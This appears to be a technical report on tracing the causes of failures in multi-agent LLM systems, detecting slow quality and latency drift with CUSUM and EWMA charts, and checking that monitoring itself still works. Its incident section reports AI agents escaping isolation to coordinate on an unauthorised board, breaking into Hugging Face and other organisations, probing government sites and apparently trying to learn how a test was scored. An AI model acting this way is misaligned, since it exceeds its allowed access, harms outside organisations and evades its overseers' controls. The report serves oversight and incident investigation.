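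In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, TELBench, from 1,000 runs of agents that research questions on the web. They divided each run into segments with one goal each. Their method lists the claims that an agent relies on, looks for evidence in the log that supports or contradicts each one, and traces which later segments depend on the doubtful claims. For the leak claim, the list would include a repair cost of $6,200, which the quote supports and the invoice contradicts.

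| Benchmark | Runs | Typical length | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 184 | Up to 10 steps, or 5 to 130 | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 | About 25 steps | 33.3% |
| Barke and colleagues: retail service | 39 | 36 steps | 42.7% |
| Barke and colleagues: Magentic-One | 44 | 33 steps | 36.4% |
| Barke and colleagues: mixed tasks | 45 | 10 steps | 61.5% |
| Barke and colleagues: cloud incidents | 42 | 3 steps | 82.5% |
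| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 12 segments | 24.1% |

The length for Chen's runs comes from *ReCast* (2026), which counted an average of 25.1 candidate steps in 175 of them.

The 82.5% is much higher than the other results, but a random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time. Barke's figures also use the version of the method that scored best on each group of tasks. On the cloud incidents, that version didn't use the list of broken rules. The best versions found the right step in about 95 of the 170 runs, compared with about 83 for a plain GPT-5 judge. The paper's headline improvement of 75% is over an adapted version of Zhang's method, which did much worse than the plain judge on the retail and mixed tasks.

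The abstract of the TELBench paper claims gains of up to 30 percentage points both in finding erroneous segments and in finding the first one, but the gain for the first error was at most 13.4 points over the whole benchmark. The method is much better at recognising that part of a run is unreliable than at finding where the errors began.

### Which figures are comparable?

Comparisons within a study are the most reliable, because the runs, labels and scoring stay the same. The closest to a fair comparison between years is on Magentic-One, because Barke's 44 runs come from Zhang's collection. GPT-4o found the right step in at most 12.3% of Zhang's Magentic-One runs. In Barke's sample, a plain GPT-5 judge found it in 32.6% of runs and Barke's full method in 36.4%, a difference of fewer than two runs out of 44. Newer models probably explain much of the rest of the improvement since Zhang's result,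 but Barke's team also relabelled the runs under its own definition.

*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on Zhang's 126 shorter runs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.516 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.373. The main text gives each model a single score, rather than separate scores for identifying the agent and the step. GPT-5.5's score is about double the best 2025 result for steps on those runs but slightly below the best result for agents, so we can't tell from it how much the models have improved.

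Other benchmarks require a different kind of answer. *CodeTracer* (2026) uses 4,354 annotated runs of coding agents and reports precision and recall for steps, so a method can score well and still miss the first mistake.

*DoVer* (2025) tests a suspected cause by changing the message or plan and running the rest of the task again. This gives stronger evidence than a judge's opinion. A successful repair shows that the change was enough to prevent the failure, but an earlier change might have prevented it too. In the leak claim, telling the assessor to open the invoice would probably fix the payment, even though the document reader made the original mistake. The method also needs a system that can save and restore its state, and adding that took considerable engineering work in two of the systems *DoVer* covers.

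### How far do human experts agree?

Zhang's three annotators spent about 84 hours on the 184 failures, or nearly half an hour on each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed those to settle them.

Chen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much the experts agreed before discussing their answers. Alpha is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step.

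Barke and colleagues report 0.89 on a similar measure, Cohen's kappa, but from only 30 of their 170 runs. They cite it as evidence that annotators apply the failure categories consistently, so it may be weak evidence of agreement on the step.

Two language models proposed the error labels for TELBench, and experts then accepted, changed or added to them. The labels may therefore omit mistakes that language models tend to overlook. TELBench also includes only runs with clear error boundaries and enough evidence in the log. Investigators can't choose their cases this way, so their accuracy will probably be lower.

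A tool that finds 30% of the labelled steps still performs poorly, even if some of its other answers are defensible ones that the annotators didn't choose. But as tools improve, it will become harder to tell such answers from wrong ones.

### Why the cause is often upstream of the symptom

The wrong price in the leak claim entered the record two handoffs before the payment. Barrak's pipeline study found the same pattern on a larger scale, where a flawed first plan was the best predictor of failure.

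The taxonomy in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain this. Barke and colleagues summarise it as organising failures by design, coordination and verification. A design problem can show up as a verification problem. Suppose nobody has told the document reader that an invoice overrides a quote. The reader passes on the wrong price without mentioning the conflict, and the assessor approves it. An investigator who starts from the approval would see a failed check, and might add a second checker without correcting the reader's instructions.

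Automated judges make this mistake too. In one of Barke's examples, the orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. At step 51, a safety filter blocked one of its requests, and the judge labelled the block as the cause of the failure. The block was real and came with clear evidence, but the run had gone wrong long before it.

The earliest visible mistake in a run may not have caused the failure, because many mistakes do no lasting harm. In the TELBench study, Wang and colleagues found errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended with a correct answer. An investigator has to show that later steps depended on the mistake, and the influence graph and counterfactual replay help with this.

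Sometimes the cause lies outside the agents' steps. Shah and colleagues traced 28.0% of 385 faults in agent software to mismatched data formats. They also found that incorrect times usually came from faulty date conversion, and that weak error handling and limited logging often hid such causes. If a conversion error gives the assessor the wrong date for a leak, a judge that must name an agent will probably attribute the failure to the assessor. Raj and colleagues let their judge attribute a failure to the model, the software around it, the environment or the program that grades the result.

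### When the record is incomplete

Chen's team provides the clearest evidence that better records improve attribution. Given only the agents' outputs, a judge found 54% of the responsible components and 17% of the responsible steps. When the team added the agents' inputs and a description of the system, the same judge found 66% and 30% for the same failures. The team also examined the logs of Zhang's 184 failures, which contain only outputs, and concluded that developers couldn't reliably use them to attribute at least 21% of the failures.

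In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested which fields matter. They generated 216 faulty runs in which one component picks a valid reference that is wrong for the task, such as one for a different order. Later components follow it correctly, so every operation succeeds, as in the leak claim, but the system updates the wrong record. A final check detects the mismatch.

Five language models then tried to find the step that introduced the wrong reference. With the full record, they succeeded in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. With only the fields that Zhu and Pu could map directly to OpenTelemetry's conventions, the models still detected almost every failure but found at most 0.5% of these steps. Hiding the content of the agents' decisions reduced that share to zero for every model.

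The zero is partly a result of how the test works. The faulty runs come in pairs that differ only in where the wrong choice entered. Once the decisions are hidden, the two runs look identical, so even a perfect investigator would find only half of the origins on average. The OpenTelemetry result shows what a team could lose by not recording prompts and responses. It isn't a reason to avoid the format, because Zhu and Pu used a conservative set of fields, and the real conventions let a team turn that recording on.

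When a record fits more than one cause, an investigator should say that the cause can't be determined from it. Zhu and Pu gave models pairs of identical records with different origins and told them to name a cause only if the evidence supported it. This instruction reduced unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three models, but the other two still named a cause every time. An insurer that uses a model to judge the cause of claims should test it on claims with the crucial field removed. Otherwise, the insurer may receive confident explanations for claims whose cause can't be determined.

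### When the record is complete but hard to read

Reconstructions are less accurate for longer logs, even when the logs contain all the evidence. In Zhang's longest logs, which have 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. On TELBench, the best overall method found the first error in 32.2% of the easier runs and 12.0% of the harder ones, which tend to be longer and contain more harmless searching.

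Raj and colleagues think that judges stop too early, leaving the rest of the log unread once they find a plausible explanation. To counter this, they ask the judge three more times after its first answer to challenge that answer and look for evidence it hasn't examined. As a control, they ask another copy of the judge only to reconsider its answer.

The test covered 50 failures, with a median of 286,000 tokens of records each. With the extra search, Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.471 to 0.608, compared with 0.479 in a control where the model was only asked to reconsider. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.356 to 0.569 but got the same score in the control, so the search itself made no measurable difference. These scores measure whether the judge named the right type of failure, which is easier than finding the step that caused it.

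The gains on TELBench were small in absolute terms. Raj's team used 33 of the benchmark's runs, and GPT-5.5 went from six correct answers to eight.

More questioning made results worse on short logs, with GPT-5.5's score on Zhang's shorter runs falling from 0.516 to 0.437. The judge had already read almost everything, so the extra questions mostly led it to change correct answers. In two of the three benchmarks with large records, the method also gave no improvement on the longest third of the logs, where an insurer would presumably want it most.

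Combining answers from several judges did not improve the results. On a benchmark of 148 runs, Opus 4.8 scored 0.482 with a single answer and 0.430 with a majority vote over four separate answers. A panel of four different models did no better than the vote. If all the judges miss the same page of the log, voting makes their wrong answer look more reliable without correcting it.

The further search raised the cost from $1.59 to $3.43 per run with Opus 4.8. If the logs were similar, searching the 50 wrong claims that the insurer handles each day would cost about $172 a day. This is cheap compared with half an hour of an expert's time per claim, but the saving disappears if engineers then spend a day fixing the wrong agent. It would be sensible to ask for a few candidate steps, with the evidence for each, and have a person check those first.

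### When no single step caused the harm

Zhang's definition assumes that one correction would have prevented the failure. Suppose the document reader takes the price from the quote, and the payer also sends the money to an old bank account. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves a wrong payment, so neither is decisive unless the definition also treats the later steps as corrected. An investigator who insists on a single cause will miss one of the two mistakes.

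In other cases, each agent behaves reasonably but the combination fails. The survey of agent operations by Wang and colleagues gives the example of a poorly defined task, which can lead agents to chase and block one another, and notes that planning failures often can't be attributed to a single faulty agent. The survey of log analysis by Wang and colleagues recommends examining handoffs, communication channels and dependencies as well as individual agents and steps.

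The AI Village's four-day search for an invented list of 93 contacts shows how this can happen through a shared file. One agent had created an empty file with a matching name, which gave the others a reason to think the list existed. Each agent's search would have looked sensible in its own trace, because other agents had mentioned the document.

Under Zhang's definition, the cause is the invention of the list. That fairly describes where the error began, but it doesn't explain why it lasted four days. Language models will sometimes invent things, so it may be more useful to stop agents from treating each other's claims as evidence. A record of file contents would have helped. Every empty file has the same hash, so a simple rule could have warned the agents that the file with the promising name was empty.

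### How long did attribution take in real incidents?

Real investigations begin with less than a benchmark provides. Nobody hands the investigator a failed run with a clear start and end, and someone first has to notice that anything happened. Public accounts give these dates for three incidents in 2026, where "by" marks the latest possible date:

| Incident | Occurred | Noticed | Attributed | Disclosed |
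|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July | 20 July | 16 July |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents probed US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

Anthropic's incidents happened during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). The earliest took place three to four months before the public heard about it, although Anthropic may have noticed the incidents sooner. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that agents probed government websites.

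Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after the disclosure and a week after the attack ended.

The agents' messages and files were central to the reconstruction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation*, published on 26 August, that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. A graph of authorised handoffs would probably have shown 1,200 unconnected agents.

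The attack began in OpenAI's test environment and ended in Hugging Face's systems, so neither company's records could cover all of it. Raj and colleagues write that investigators had to reconstruct the actions across both environments and go through the record repeatedly, each time finding evidence they had missed before. A shared trace identifier would probably not have joined the two sets of records, because it works only when the software on both sides passes it on.

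It is hard to identify a decisive step in a case like this. Stopping any one of the 700 agents would probably not have prevented the break-in. The weaknesses in the test environment are a better candidate, but they aren't a step any agent took. The agents' motive was harder to establish than their participation. Even with their messages, METR concluded only that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

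## How is slow degradation found in monitoring data?

A program can find slow degradation by comparing each day's figures with a fixed baseline and adding up the small differences. This statistical method is decades old and works well for response times. Finding the cause takes more effort. A slower agent also isn't necessarily doing worse work. In two well-documented declines in quality, in 2025 and 2026, users noticed the problem before the provider's tests detected it.

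### A drift that two common alarms miss

Suppose the document reader's 95th-percentile response time is 12 seconds in its first month, with a daily standard deviation of 0.6 seconds. It then grows by 0.5% a day, or 0.06 seconds at first. Few people would spot this on a chart, because the daily variation is ten times as large.

The insurer has a fixed alarm at 20 seconds. After d days of growth the response time is 12 × 1.005ᵈ, which passes 20 on day 103. Random variation would probably set off the alarm about a week earlier, but by then the reader would have been slowing down for three months.

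A rolling baseline can also miss slow degradation, because the baseline drifts too. Each day the program averages the previous 14 days and raises an alarm if the new figure is more than three standard deviations, or 1.8 seconds, above that average. The average's midpoint is 7.5 days in the past, so at first it trails the current figure by 7.5 × 0.06, or 0.45 seconds, which is a quarter of the gap that triggers the alarm. The gap is still only about 0.7 seconds when the response time reaches 20 seconds. Noise would set off the alarm every couple of months at first, but the next day's figure would usually be back within the limit, and an engineer would reasonably take it for a false alarm.

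A frozen baseline keeps the first month's mean and standard deviation. The same three-sigma rule then raises an alarm at 13.8 seconds, which drift alone would reach on day 29. Noise would typically trigger the alarm earlier, on about day 18. The insurer therefore gets most of the improvement by keeping the baseline fixed.

A frozen baseline goes out of date when the insurer deliberately changes the system, for example by switching models. The team then has to freeze a new baseline and record the reason. If it does this after every alarm without looking for the cause, it has a rolling baseline again. A rolling baseline is still useful for detecting sudden changes, so it makes sense to run both.

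### Adding up small deviations

A three-sigma alarm judges each day separately and throws away the evidence of the days before. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps it. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, traces the method to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. First the program converts each day's figure x into standard deviations from the frozen mean μ₀:

yₙ = (xₙ − μ₀) / σ₀

Then it updates two sums, one for increases and one for decreases. Both start at zero:

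Cₙ⁺ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁⁺ + yₙ − k)

Cₙ⁻ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁⁻ − yₙ − k)

The alarm goes off when either sum exceeds a limit h. The program subtracts an allowance k from each day's deviation, because otherwise the sums would wander further and further from zero even in a healthy system. The sums never go below zero, so a long run of good days can't offset a later decline and hide it.

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, and ignoring noise, the document reader's figures are:

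| Day | Response time | Standard deviations above baseline | Upward sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.30 s | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 12.61 s | 1.02 | 1.58 |
| 14 | 12.87 s | 1.45 | 4.73 |
| 15 | 12.93 s | 1.55 | 5.78 |

The alarm goes off on day 15, when the response time has risen by less than 8%. Noise can move the date by several days.

The allowance should be half the shift the team wants to detect. A figure halfway between the old mean and the new one is equally likely under both. A higher figure is evidence for the new mean, and the CUSUM adds up that evidence. According to Bourazas, Moustakides proved in 1986 that a CUSUM with this allowance detects a shift of the chosen size sooner than any other chart with the same average time between false alarms.

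The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is a smoother alternative that Roberts introduced in 1959, according to *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. It gives the newest figure a weight of λ and shrinks the weight of each older one by a factor of 1 − λ:

zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)zₙ₋₁, with z₀ = μ₀

The alarm goes off when zₙ leaves the range

μ₀ ± Lσ₀ √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁿ] )

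The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938. With these settings, the document reader's upper limit is about 12.59 seconds, and its average passes that limit on day 14.

SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, a software manual, gives λ = 2/(w + 1) as the setting that matches an EWMA to a plain moving average of w readings, so λ = 0.2 corresponds to a nine-day window. A nine-day average would hide this drift if the insurer used it as the baseline, but here it reveals the drift because the program compares it with a fixed mean.

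### How many false alarms are worth a faster warning?

Statisticians describe an alarm by its average run length, the average number of readings before it goes off. This number should be high when nothing has changed and low after a real change. The textbook chapter gives these values:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma alarm | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2, L = 2.938) |
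|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

With one reading a day, the three-sigma alarm would take an average of 44 days to detect a lasting rise of 0.6 seconds (one standard deviation), while the CUSUM would take 10. The three-sigma alarm is slightly faster for a jump of three standard deviations, so people often run both, according to the chapter.

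These are averages, so a CUSUM with 465 days between false alarms still has about an 18% chance of giving one in its first 90 days. The table also assumes a sudden shift, but the reader slows down gradually. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) provides free software that can calculate run lengths for a drift.

Bourazas gives an approximation by Siegmund that shows what drives the false alarms. For one of the two sums,

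average run length ≈ [e^(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1] / (2k²)

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this gives 938 days, or 469 for the two sums together. Because h is in the exponent, raising it from 5 to 8 extends the interval between false alarms from 469 days to about 9,600. The document reader's drift would set off the alarm on day 17, only two days later than with h = 5. For a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the average detection delay grows from 10 days to 16.

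The formula also shows that the method is sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the insurer estimates the mean from 30 days of data, the estimate has a standard error of 0.11 seconds. An estimate that is too low by that much cuts the interval between false upward alarms from 938 days to about 225.

### When did the change begin?

An engineer who knows the start date can look for a software release or new prompt on that day. Bourazas dates the change to the first reading after the CUSUM was last at zero. In the reader's case that is day 5. The drift began on day 1, but the first four rises were smaller than the allowance, so the CUSUM stayed at zero until then.

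Noise can also make the estimate too early. In the textbook chapter's example, the mean rises at the eighth of 15 readings and the CUSUM raises an alarm at the twelfth. The sum was last zero at the first reading, so the rule dates the change to the second, six readings too early.

A change-point test looks back over a whole record. In its simplest form, the program splits the record after each day t in turn, calculates the mean on either side, and divides their difference by its standard error:

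T(t) = |mean after − mean before| / (σ √(1/t + 1/(n − t)))

The split with the highest T is the best candidate. The threshold has to be higher than for a single comparison, because the largest of many values is often high by chance. If the days are independent, an engineer can set the threshold by shuffling them into random order a thousand times and recording the highest T each time.

This test assumes a sudden step. On a steady rise, the difference between the two means is the same wherever the program makes the split, and the standard error is smallest in the middle. After 60 days of drift, the test would point to about day 30, though nothing special happened then. To avoid this, the engineer can also fit a line that stays flat until some date and then slopes, and check whether it fits better than the step.

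### Cycles, related days and changing work

Response times often vary by day of the week. If claims pile up over the weekend, the reader may be slower every Monday. The insurer could compare each Monday with earlier Mondays, but two months of data give only eight values per weekday. A simpler method is to average the seven daily figures and update the CUSUM once a week. If the days are independent, the weekly average has a standard deviation of about 0.23 seconds. With weekly updates, the reader's drift would trigger the alarm on day 21 instead of day 15.

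Neighbouring days also tend to resemble each other even without a cycle, because a busy spell or a slow server can last several days. This autocorrelation can cause extra false alarms in a CUSUM, because one long disturbance is counted as many separate pieces of evidence. In an example from Bourazas, an upward CUSUM that should give a false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38 if each reading keeps half of the previous one's deviation from the mean.

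The standard remedy is to predict each day's value from the previous day's and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors. This restores the false alarm rate but slows detection, because the predictions adjust to half of any lasting change. A shift of one standard deviation in the data becomes a shift of 0.58 standard deviations in the errors, and the average delay with k = 0.5 and h = 5 rises from 10 days to about 28. The alarm for the reader's drift moves to day 20.

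A change in the mix of claims can look like drift. Suppose the reader takes more than 12 seconds on 3% of leak claims and 20% of roof claims. When 12% of claims are for roofs and the rest are for leaks, about 5% of all claims take longer than 12 seconds, so the 95th percentile is about 12 seconds. If storms gradually raise the share of roof claims to 30%, about 8% do, and the percentile rises even though the reader handles each type as fast as before.

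The opposite error, missing a real slowdown, is harder to notice. If the share of roof claims falls to 5% while the slow share of leak claims rises from 3% to 4%, the overall slow share is 4.8%, and the chart looks healthy. The insurer can avoid both errors by charting each claim type separately or by weighting the types by their baseline shares. With roof claims weighted at their original 12%, the overall slow share in this example is 5.9%, which shows the slowdown.

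### False alarms across hundreds of charts

Four agents with 20 metrics each, broken down by five types of claim, give 400 series. If each series has a false alarm every 465 days, the insurer gets about six false alarms a week.

Raising h from 5 to 8 reduces this to about one false alarm every 24 days, by Siegmund's formula. The real rate will probably be higher, because the formula assumes normally distributed, independent readings, and response times often have more extreme values. The insurer should check the rate by running the charts on several months of records in which it found no fault.

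It could also keep h = 5 for the few series where an early warning is worth the extra work, such as the share of claims the system pays from quotes. Alarms that start within a few days of each other should go to an engineer as one group, with a list of what the series have in common. If all four agents slow down at once, one investigation of the model provider is more useful than four separate ones. These alarms can be filed as tickets without waking anyone, since burn-rate alerts already cover emergencies.

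### Which part is slower?

On day 15, an engineer opens the ticket for the document reader. Percentiles of the separate parts don't add up to the percentile of the whole, so the engineer takes the roughly 200 claims a day between the 94th and 96th percentiles and averages how long each part took:

| Part of the reader's work | Baseline | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the documents | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
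| Waiting for the model to become available | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Model reads the input | 3.5 s | 4.3 s |
| Model writes the output | 6.0 s | 6.1 s |
| Total | 12.0 s | 12.9 s |

Nearly all the extra time goes into reading the input. The average input has grown from 20,000 tokens to 24,600, but the reading time per token hasn't changed. The extra tokens come from the shared file of supplier notes, which every copy of the reader loads in full and which grows by about 300 tokens a day. Trimming the file and rerunning some of the claims would confirm the cause.

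Other causes leave different signs in the spans:

| Cause | What changes | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Longer contexts | Input tokens rise, time per token doesn't | Rerun old claims with the extra text removed |
| Retries | Attempts per operation rise | Chart first attempts separately |
| Slower tool | The tool's spans lengthen for every agent that uses it | Send the tool one fixed request each day |
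| Load | Busy hours slow down, nights don't | Compare hours with similar traffic |
| Change by the provider | Time per token or the answers change, often from one date | Run fixed inputs every day |

The shape of the rise is also a clue to its cause. If retries add ten seconds each and affect 4% of claims, they barely move the 95th percentile. Once they affect more than 5%, the percentile jumps. A smooth rise of 0.5% a day is more likely to come from something that affects most claims a little.

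Running fixed inputs is the most useful check on the list. Suppose the insurer runs the same 50 documents through the reader each day, with the prompt and notes file as they were at launch. If the reader slows down on these documents too, the cause is in the model, the tools or the load. If it slows down only on live claims, something about the inputs has changed.

### Does slower mean worse?

A slower policy database or a busier provider delays the answer without changing it, unless an agent times out and continues without the information it requested. A retry that repeats the same request has little effect on quality, but retries can also be a sign that an agent keeps producing invalid output.

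Longer contexts could improve or reduce quality. The growing notes file may help the reader recognise unusual invoices, or it may make the reader overlook an important instruction. The insurer can test this by running a few hundred claims with known answers, once with the full file and once with a trimmed one, and comparing speed and accuracy.

An agent's response times can improve while the quality of its work declines. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that longer thinking generally improves a model's output. In March 2026, Anthropic reduced the default amount of thinking in Claude Code, its coding agent, because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the new setting was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. Users soon complained that the agent felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed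 the change after five weeks, during which a chart of response times would have shown an improvement.

So a latency alarm is a reason to check quality, not a measure of it. The CUSUM can follow quality directly if the insurer records a suitable count. In the earlier example, the number of claims paid from quotes rises from 30 to 90 a day over six weeks. Bourazas gives a version for counts that follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events at a steady average rate. To detect a rise from λ₀ to λ₁ events a day, the program adds each day's count and subtracts

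k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / (ln λ₁ − ln λ₀)

For a rise from 30 to 45, k is 37. If the count rose steadily and the limit were 20 claims, the sum would raise an alarm on day 10, when the system would be paying about 44 claims a day from quotes. Sampled correctness would take much longer to show the change. Scores from an LLM judge would show it sooner, but the judge can drift too.

### Changes behind the model's interface

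The insurer's code calls a hosted model by name, and the insurer can't see the servers that run it. A change in the model's recorded version is easy to find. If the model changes but its name and recorded version don't, the insurer has to compare answers to detect the change. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one changed answer is weak evidence that the model has changed.

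A permutation test allows for random variation in the answers. The program sends each fixed prompt 20 times during the baseline period and 20 times this week. It measures how much the two sets differ, for example in the share of answers that take the amount from the invoice. It then divides all 40 answers at random into two new sets of 20 and measures the difference again, repeating both steps a thousand times. If only 1% of the random divisions produce a difference at least as large as the real one, something has probably changed.

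Detecting small changes takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% at the usual 5% significance level, the insurer needs about 1,800 independent answers from before the change and another 1,800 from after it. Using the same questions both times can reduce that number. Large changes, such as GPT-4's decline on prime numbers in 2023, are much easier to detect.

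### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes these to three bugs in the software that runs the models. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer contexts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The other two bugs began on 25 and 26 August and disrupted how the models chose tokens, so an English answer might contain a word of Thai.

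At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix for the first bug on 4 September, a month after the bug appeared. Its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The share of requests affected probably mattered too. Suppose a model gets 90% of test questions right on the correct servers and 45% on the wrong ones. The 45% is illustrative, because Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the answers were. With 0.8% of requests on the wrong servers, overall accuracy falls by 0.36 percentage points, and detecting that reliably would take about 110,000 questions each before and after the decline. With 16% on the wrong servers, about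 350 each would be enough.

Averages also hid the problem because it affected users unevenly. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one misdirected message, and some had many, while others saw nothing unusual. Separate charts for each type of server could have shown the difference immediately, but only Anthropic could have made them, and a customer could at most have compared its own sessions.

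Anthropic says it also lacked a clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to the routine change made that day. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but made the bugs harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

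### Claude Code in 2026

The following spring, three changes to Claude Code similarly reduced its quality, according to Anthropic. The first was the lower thinking setting. The second, on 26 March, was meant to make sessions quicker to resume after an hour's break by deleting the model's old reasoning once. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. The third, on 16 April, was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in most final answers.

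Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its evaluations. The reasoning bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test. An unrelated change to the display suppressed the bug in most sessions, and finding the cause took more than a week. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from the word limits. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the limits on 20 April.

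Fortune (2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Some users felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints. These reports confirm that people noticed a decline, but the only account of its causes is the company's.

The faults were in the software around the model and did not affect the API. A customer who sent fixed prompts straight to the model would have found nothing wrong, so the insurer should run its fixed documents through the same software that handles real claims.

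The reasoning bug may also have shown up in the cost data, because it deleted text on each turn and so prevented the system from reusing stored input. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of reused tokens in resumed sessions might have revealed the bug before anyone could measure a loss of quality.

### Do agents get worse over long runs?

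In all these cases, somebody changed the software. Agents might also deteriorate without such a change, as old messages and notes pile up and their mistakes become inputs to later work. Little research has covered this so far. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers related to validating agent systems, of which 14 were mainly about whether systems remain valid over time, compared with 105 on their behaviour.

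The most dramatic figures come from Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*. Rath compares agents' behaviour with their first 20 interactions using an index of 12 measures, including tool choice, agreement between agents and length of response. The paper's comparison of drifted and stable systems gives:

| Measure | Stable | Drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 87.3% | 50.6% |
| Time per task | 8.7 min | 14.2 min |
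| Tokens per task | 12,400 | 18,900 |
| Human interventions per task | 0.31 | 0.98 |

The figures come from 847 workflows in which Rath simulated the behaviour of agents instead of running real ones, so they show what follows from the model's assumptions. The paper makes this clear in most places, but its limitations section refers to data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months, which a reader could easily mistake for field measurements.

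The comparison is also partly circular. The rate of human intervention is one of the 12 measures in the index, so systems that the index classifies as drifted tend to need more intervention. The insurer can't use the simulation to find out whether rising response times predict wrong payments, because the model already links them.

Liu's company preprint covers 154,906 readings of a health score that combines 20 signals, collected over 15 days from six agent profiles in live use. Liu reports that the best method predicted whether the score would rise or fall over the next eight hours with 76.8% accuracy. But the score fell in 76.8% of cases, so always predicting a fall would have been just as accurate. Liu identified only two episodes of degradation in that time, too few to show how reliably the score warns of one.

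The mechanisms Rath proposes are still plausible, and the insurer could test them with little effort. If the 20 copies of the document reader keep some history between claims, the insurer could assign claims at random, restart ten copies with a clean context every night and leave the other ten running. A growing gap in speed or accuracy between the two groups would show that the accumulated history is the cause, since a change by the provider or a new mix of claims would affect both groups equally.

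## How do operators know the monitoring still works?

Suppose a software update breaks the connection that carries the payer's records to the insurer's dashboard. The payer keeps sending money, but the chart of failed transfers drops to 0% and stays green all day, because the program behind it counts failures and no longer receives any records. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) divides AI systems into 11 layers that can fail. One of them is monitoring, and the first fault listed for it is silent failure.

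Operators can find this fault only by checking the dashboard against information that reaches them by another route, such as the bank's own list of transfers.

### Zero or missing?

In a normal hour, the payer might report 383 transfers and no failures, which is a failure rate of 0%. After the update, it reports nothing, so the rate is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Charting software may draw both as a flat line at zero. The alerts on late claims have the same weakness, since a program that receives no claims also receives no late ones.

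The payer should therefore report attempts as well as failures, and send an explicit zero when it has had no failures. The chart should show a gap when data is missing, along with the age of the newest record.

An alarm can also go off when records stop. The simplest kind watches for silence in normal traffic, which works well in the daytime but badly at night. If only 30 claims an hour arrive overnight, about 8% of five-minute periods contain none. A heartbeat avoids this problem because each agent's program sends a small record every minute, whether or not it has work. A separate program raises an alarm after three missed beats. If 1% of beats are lost at random, each sender would cause a false alarm about once in two years.

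The heartbeat has to travel the same route as the real records, or it can keep arriving after they have stopped. The program that waits for it should run on different machines from the monitoring system, so that one power cut can't stop both.

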